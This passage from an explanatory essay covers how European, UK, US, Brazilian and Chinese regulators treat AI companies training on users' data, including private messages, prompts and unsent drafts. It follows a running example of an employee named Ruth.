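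The bill's most important feature is that it covers de-identified records. Otherwise, an employer could remove the names and sell the rest, as Spirit did. The ban would also protect people who have no union to negotiate for them. But it would apply in only one state, and Spirit was based in Florida, so the ban might have done little for most of the airline's staff.

A ban this broad could also stop projects that employees want. Suppose a help desk's staff are tired of answering the same 20 questions and ask their employer to train an internal assistant on their old replies, with the customers' details removed. A rule that allowed such training with the staff's agreement would be better than a total ban, as long as managers could not find out who had refused.

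### Confidential drafts in personal accounts

Employees can also expose their employers' confidential information. Suppose Ruth's manager is working at home on a draft announcing redundancies. The company pays for a business version of ChatGPT that does not train on its data, but the manager pastes the draft into a personal account that is already open on the laptop. OpenAI trains on conversations in personal accounts unless the user opts out. The company's contract does not cover this conversation, and the company cannot change the setting or delete the chat because the account belongs to the manager.

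In this case, the employer depends on a choice that the manager, like most people in Grosse and Ebert's survey, may not know about. The 30 people who might lose their jobs have even less control because they don't know about the draft. A model is unlikely to memorize a message it sees once, but an OpenAI contractor could read it.

Employers also have a legal reason to prevent this, because in the United States a company can lose trade secret protection for information it has not taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Rules such as Washington State University's limits on personal Copilot plans probably work better when the employer also provides an equally convenient business account, because people with deadlines will use whatever tool is already open.

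AI companies could keep some work material out of training without reading more of anyone's text. A project's address often shows that it belongs to an organisation, so a coding tool could exclude that project whatever the programmer's personal setting. Zed's licence check already works in a similar way. This is harder for chatbots, because a redundancy notice pasted into a chat window has no address.

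## What regulators have decided

The 30 people affected by the redundancy notice can't change the manager's chatbot settings, but a regulator can ban training on such messages regardless of the settings. European regulators have mostly let companies train on users' data without consent, provided the companies explain what they are doing and let people object. But in December 2026, Ireland's regulator rejected training on private messages. Most of the other decisions concern public posts, chatbots and voice recordings, so applying them to unsent drafts takes some interpretation.

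### Training without consent under European law

The GDPR sets out six legal grounds for processing personal data (any information about an identifiable living person). Consent is one, but companies that train on user data by default usually rely on another, *legitimate interest*.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. In its guidelines on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), the board says the law doesn't rank its six legal grounds for processing personal data. It also warns companies not to choose legitimate interest just because it seems less demanding than the others.

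Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB in September 2024 how this ground applies to AI models, because the national authorities had no common position. The answer was the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company has to meet three conditions:

1. *Purpose.* Its interest is lawful, precisely described and real. Developing a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
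2. *Necessity.* Training on the data serves that purpose, and no less intrusive method would do.
3. *Balance.* The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's interest.

The company has to make this assessment before it starts and keep a record of it, and regulators can check the result. *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026) reports that an Irish commissioner confirmed this for AI companies in April.

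### Would an editor that trains on drafts pass?

Suppose the maker of Ruth's editor wants to train on everyone's unsent drafts unless they opt out. The company should meet the first condition easily if it states a specific purpose, such as "training a model to predict the next edit in an email", rather than a vague one like "improving our services". In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users couldn't reasonably expect it.

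Necessity is harder to show. GitHub and Zed found that finished code was a poor substitute for records of editing, which helps the company explain why it wants drafts. But Zed's volunteers supplied hundreds of thousands of usable requests a week, so the company would still have to explain why it needs drafts from people who haven't volunteered.

The outcome depends largely on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. The EDPB asks whether it would work "just as effectively". A company could answer that a model trained on volunteers' drafts is slightly worse. But the EDPB also quotes a 2008 opinion by Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought an alternative only had to "perform adequately". By that standard, volunteers' data would be enough if it produced a decent editing model. Such opinions don't bind the court, so the company has the stronger argument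 for now.

Under the GDPR, a company is still responsible for demonstrating that it complies. Without a direct comparison between the two ways of collecting data, it can't easily show that data from volunteers is insufficient.

Using unsent text would count against a company when its interests are weighed against users' rights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers how private the data is, how much the company collects, and what could happen to the people concerned. It also notes that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. The EDPB was writing mainly about companies that copy public websites, but the concern is at least as strong for private drafts.

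The EDPB gives considerable weight to what people can reasonably expect. It looks at whether the data was public, what the service is for, and how the company obtained the data. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to make training something users can reasonably expect. Most of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know that companies could train on what they typed, and presumably even fewer would expect companies to train on text they had deleted. Ruth's manager, whose message appears below her draft, may have no relationship with the company that makes the editor.

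A company can strengthen its legal position with safeguards such as an opt-out. People in the EU can already object to processing based on legitimate interest, but only on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. An unconditional opt-out before training begins goes further, so it can help make the training lawful even though it isn't consent.

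The EDPB also suggests replacing names with invented ones and leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object. That delay would be hard to fit into Composer's five-hour cycle. Steps that the law already requires do not count as additional safeguards.

The table below applies the test to different records from Ruth's editor. The last column is an assessment, not the result of any ruling.

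| Record | In the company's favour | Against the company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of suggestions kept and rejected | Reveals very little and helps measure quality | Ruth may not expect it | Probably lawful |
| Lines by the assistant that Ruth replaced | Mostly the assistant's own words | They may repeat what she told it | Could be lawful with filters and an opt-out |
| Prompts | Ruth chose to submit them to the assistant | They may contain secrets and other people's words | Depends on the safeguards |
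| Text Ruth typed and then deleted | Useful for predicting edits | She chose to withhold it, and volunteers could supply similar text | Probably unlawful |

Regulators could realistically reach different decisions about drafts, edits and interaction traces, because they already assess an AI company's activities separately. According to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT considered training on users' prompts separately from collecting the original training data.

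### Health data needs a further exception

Ruth's diagnosis is also *special category data*, which the GDPR prohibits processing unless an exception applies. The category covers data about health, religion, political opinions, sexuality and some other subjects. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, so a company that trains on Ruth's diagnosis needs both a legal ground and an exception.

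Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that no exception clearly fits AI training. Explicit consent would work for what Ruth writes about her own illness, but she can't consent for a colleague whose illness she writes about. The company can filter out health data, but filters miss some of it.

The EDPB has proposed some leeway for companies that copy text from public websites. Jameson describes draft guidelines from 2026 under which sensitive data collected by accident may escape the prohibition in individual cases. The draft sets four conditions:

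1. The processing resembles what a search engine does.
2. The company doesn't intend to collect sensitive data.
3. It couldn't easily have known beforehand that it would.
4. It takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

The company that makes an editor might meet the last three conditions. It doesn't want diagnoses, can't know what Ruth will paste, and can train its model not to repeat health data. The first condition is the obstacle, because a search engine finds published pages, while Ruth's editor records what she is writing in private. To train on drafts, the company would need either a different argument or a very good filter for health data.

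### Ireland rejects training on private messages

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their main regulator under the GDPR. On 4 December 2026, the DPC announced the results of several weeks of talks with some of these companies about AI agents. A user can connect an agent to an email or messaging account so it can find information or reply to people.

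Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private messages when people used these tools, but have now committed not to. The Commission called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it does not comply with the GDPR. It promised to check that the companies keep their commitments and to take further action if necessary.

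One reason was that the people at the other end of the conversation probably don't know the agent exists. An opt-out in Ruth's settings doesn't protect her manager. The Commission is the first authority discussed here to design a limit on training to address this problem.

The Commission was less absolute about special category data. Companies may not train on it "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which could allow training with explicit consent. Several companies promised not to use it for training, and talks on this and other subjects continue.

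The Commission didn't name any of the companies. Google's October 2026 note allowed training on excerpts from connected services, including Gmail. That sounds similar, but it doesn't show that Google was one of the companies, or what it promised.

The statement is also not a formal decision. It contains little legal reasoning, imposes no penalty, and gives a court nothing obvious to review. Another company could dispute the Commission's reading of the law, and the Commission would then have to defend it in much more detail.

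Nor does the Commission mention unsent drafts, edits or prompts. Consider four places where the same sentence about Ruth's illness might appear:

- *An email in her inbox that an agent opens.* The Commission's objection clearly applies.
- *An unsent reply that quotes her manager.* The manager's words are a private message. Ruth's own words aren't yet part of any communication, though they are just as private.
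- *A prompt in a chatbot.* Ruth gave the sentence to the company herself, and the statement doesn't cover prompts as such.
- *A message she types on her phone.* Gboard trains on typing, with strong technical protections. The statement doesn't address keyboards or say whether such protections would make a difference.

The Commission's concern about people's "private space" applies both to sentences Ruth sent and to ones she deleted, so it would be strange if a company could train only on the deleted ones. Its concern about people who don't use the product applies to a draft only if it quotes or describes someone else. A company that wanted to train on drafts could use that gap, but the Commission could close it with one sentence.

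The Commission also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and encouraged them to look up how. It evidently doesn't consider all training on users' data unlawful.

### How Ireland usually regulates AI training

The December commitments are typical of the Commission's approach. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the Commission's staff before launching them in Europe. Between 2021 and 2025 the Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

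Most of these discussions ended in recommendations. When it published the report, the Data Protection Commission said it had secured significant improvements in legal grounds, transparency, data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) and the protection of children. It named the use of legitimate interest for AI training as a critical area. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for 25% of the Commission's dealings with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total.

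Transparency was a common problem, coming up in 72% of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The Commission insists that companies inform people before processing their data, and it doesn't accept a later explanation as a substitute. It also objects to notices that are hard to find or attached to features people don't use. A company that announced its training on drafts only in a developer blog post would be taking a risk.

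LinkedIn's plans show what these talks can change. In March 2025 the company told the Commission that it wanted to train its generative AI on European members' data. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025), the Commission identified several risks, and LinkedIn then:

- reduced the amount of personal data it would use
- excluded users under 18
- added filters for sensitive information
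- improved its notices and told users how to opt out

Training was due to begin in early November 2025, and LinkedIn had to report within five months on how well the measures worked. The Commission didn't approve the training, as LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025) points out, so it can still intervene. But LinkedIn could still use people's data unless they opted out, a default that users had objected to elsewhere.

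### X and Meta in Ireland

The Commission has been tougher when a company went ahead without resolving its concerns. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, started training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, with the setting switched on for everyone. According to a legal commentary by Kelly and O'Shea, X relied on legitimate interest and later added an opt-out. Critics complained that X's privacy policy, dated September 2023, didn't make clear how legitimate interest applied to AI training.

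The Commission took X to the Irish High Court in August 2024, and X agreed to suspend the processing, as McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024* records. The case ended the following month when X made the commitment permanent for posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. This didn't settle whether X could train on other posts. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on public posts.

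Meta paused its plans to train AI on European users' posts in June 2024, after complaints from noyb and talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission, which didn't need to go to court. In May 2025 Meta went ahead with a revised plan that had clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more protection for personal data. It would train on adults' public posts and the questions people asked its assistant, Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends and family.

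Meta's plan is the closest of these cases to training on drafts because it included prompts. The Commission reviewed the plan and didn't stop it, which suggests a company can train on prompts by default in Europe if it offers a proper opt-out. However, the Commission never formally ruled that Meta's training was lawful.

### A German court allows training on public posts

A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's revised plan with an urgent application to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to begin. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no equally effective method that was less intrusive. In weighing the interests, it considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make their posts private.

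The organisation couldn't appeal, but the court had made only the quick assessment that urgent cases require. A court with more time and evidence might reach a different conclusion.

The ruling supports training by default on public posts but gives much less support for training on drafts. Search engines can already find many public posts, and users wrote them for other people to read. Users can also keep a post out of Meta's training by making it private. Ruth's draft is already private, so neither argument applies to it.

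### Italy's fine and Brazil's suspension

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted earlier than most regulators. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after giving users a way to keep their chats out of training.

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained on personal data before identifying a proper legal ground and hadn't adequately informed people. It also criticised OpenAI for failing to report a data leak and for lacking age checks, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The opt-out introduced in 2023 has been more useful to ChatGPT users than the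 fine.

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend AI training on personal data from its platforms or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. It was concerned that Meta informed users poorly, made it hard to object, and used children's data. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify its objection form and exclude data from accounts of people under 18 for the time being. The authority didn't require Meta to ask adults first, so adults who didn't want their data used still had to opt out.

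### Ten developers' commitments in Britain

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also prefers negotiation. On 8 October 2026 it named ten developers that had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, Cohere and Stability AI. The changes cover clearer explanations, stricter checks on safeguards, and better ways for people to exercise their rights.

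Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes changes at two of the companies. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple will add details about its training data and filters to its privacy documents and its written assessment of legitimate interest.

These modest changes should help a determined reader, or a regulator, understand what the companies do. Unlike the Irish commitments, neither example limits what a company may train on. The ICO says it is monitoring whether all ten companies deliver.

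An eleventh company, xAI, isn't on the list because the ICO paused talks with it when the regulator opened a formal investigation into Grok. That investigation was still under way in October.

The ICO conceded that current training methods make it technically difficult for developers to comply with UK law, and it has raised this with the government. Companies could use this admission to argue for looser rules. Critics could reply that companies should change their methods to comply with the law, especially for drafts, which they can choose not to collect.

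### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its cases often depend on what a company told its customers. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company might break the law if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected.

That warning applies to secrecy more than to default training. GitHub announced its policy 30 days ahead, and Anthropic showed users a pop-up. Anthropic's new terms do cover old messages in resumed chats, but only after the user has seen a notice and continued the chat. A company that promised never to train on drafts and then trained on them under a changed privacy policy would be at much greater risk.

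In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, indefinitely and of failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. The recordings were useful to Amazon because children's speech differs from adults' and they could help Alexa understand it. The company agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data, and stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The payment equalled about 26 minutes of Amazon's 2022 revenue, so the limits on data were probably more important.

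In China, measures in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to protect users' inputs and usage records and to collect no unnecessary personal information. A technical standard from February 2024 is more concrete than anything in the EDPB's opinion. It requires companies to let users opt out of training on their inputs, and recommends placing the option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

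In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a stricter rule for AI companions and other services that imitate human relationships. Providers would generally need a user's separate consent to train on records of that user's interactions. Like some drafts, these interactions can contain things people might not write elsewhere. These rules protect users' privacy from companies but leave the Chinese state with extensive access to data.

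### A proposed change to European law

The European Commission has proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. According to EAIF's position statement on the package (2026), companies would still have to pass the balancing test, minimise data and adopt stronger safeguards.

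The proposal was still not law in late November 2026. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance staff in Ireland's financial sector, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. Privacy campaigners are therefore not the only people concerned, but companies can already train without consent if they pass the existing test.

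The proposal could improve ordinary users' position. Under present law, a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons. The new article would give people an unconditional right to object, the kind of opt-out that careful companies already offer.

The original proposal would also create a limited exception for special category data that remains in training data despite a company's efforts to keep it out. This is the greater risk for Ruth, because if a filter missed her diagnosis, the company could more easily argue that it had broken no rule. Lawmakers could exclude private drafts and messages from the exception, since a company can avoid collecting those much more easily than it can remove sensitive data from text gathered from the public internet.

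### Where the authorities agree and differ

Regulators agree on some general principles. *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (PCPD, 2025), from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner and other authorities, affirms that companies should follow data protection law when developing AI. In the cases above, regulators wanted companies to tell people about training before it starts. European and Brazilian regulators also insisted on a workable way to refuse, and several gave children extra protection.

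Regulators disagree about when a company must get users' consent before training on their data. Ireland, Brazil and the Cologne court accepted training on public posts as long as users could opt out. China's draft rules would require consent to train on conversations with AI companions. The FTC looks mainly at whether a company kept its promises. Ireland's objection to training on private messages stands out because it applies regardless of the user's settings.

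They have also used very different remedies, as the following table shows.

| Remedy | Example | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Companies in Ireland agree not to train on private messages | Keeps the text out of future models | Outsiders can't easily check |
| Suspension | Brazil stops Meta's training for two months | Gives the regulator time to negotiate | Training may resume with the same default |
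| Fine | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million | Makes a violation more expensive | The model remains, and a court may cancel the fine |
| Deletion of data | Amazon deletes children's recordings | Reduces the risk from leaks and future training | Existing models may still contain what they learned |
| Deletion of models | Everalbum deletes its face recognition models | Removes the product of the violation | Expensive, and harder with large shared models |

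The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete both the photos and the models it had developed with them. This remedy is a strong deterrent because it prevents a company from profiting from data it wasn't entitled to use.

European authorities can order a company to delete a model too, but the EDPB's opinion gives developers a possible defence. If a company can show that the chance of extracting personal data from its model is insignificant, the model counts as anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation. The company could then keep using the model even if it had trained it unlawfully, though the regulator could still punish the original violation. Anonymity is difficult to show when further training can make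 memorized addresses extractable again.

Deletion would also be hard to carry out after many rounds of training. If Cursor learned today that it had unlawfully used one programmer's edits a month ago, about 144 later versions might have inherited something from them, at a rate of one new version every five hours. It would be disproportionate to delete all of these because of one person's edits, and deleting only the first would achieve nothing. A regulator can avoid this problem by obtaining a promise before training starts, as long as it can inspect the training data to check that the company has kept the promise.
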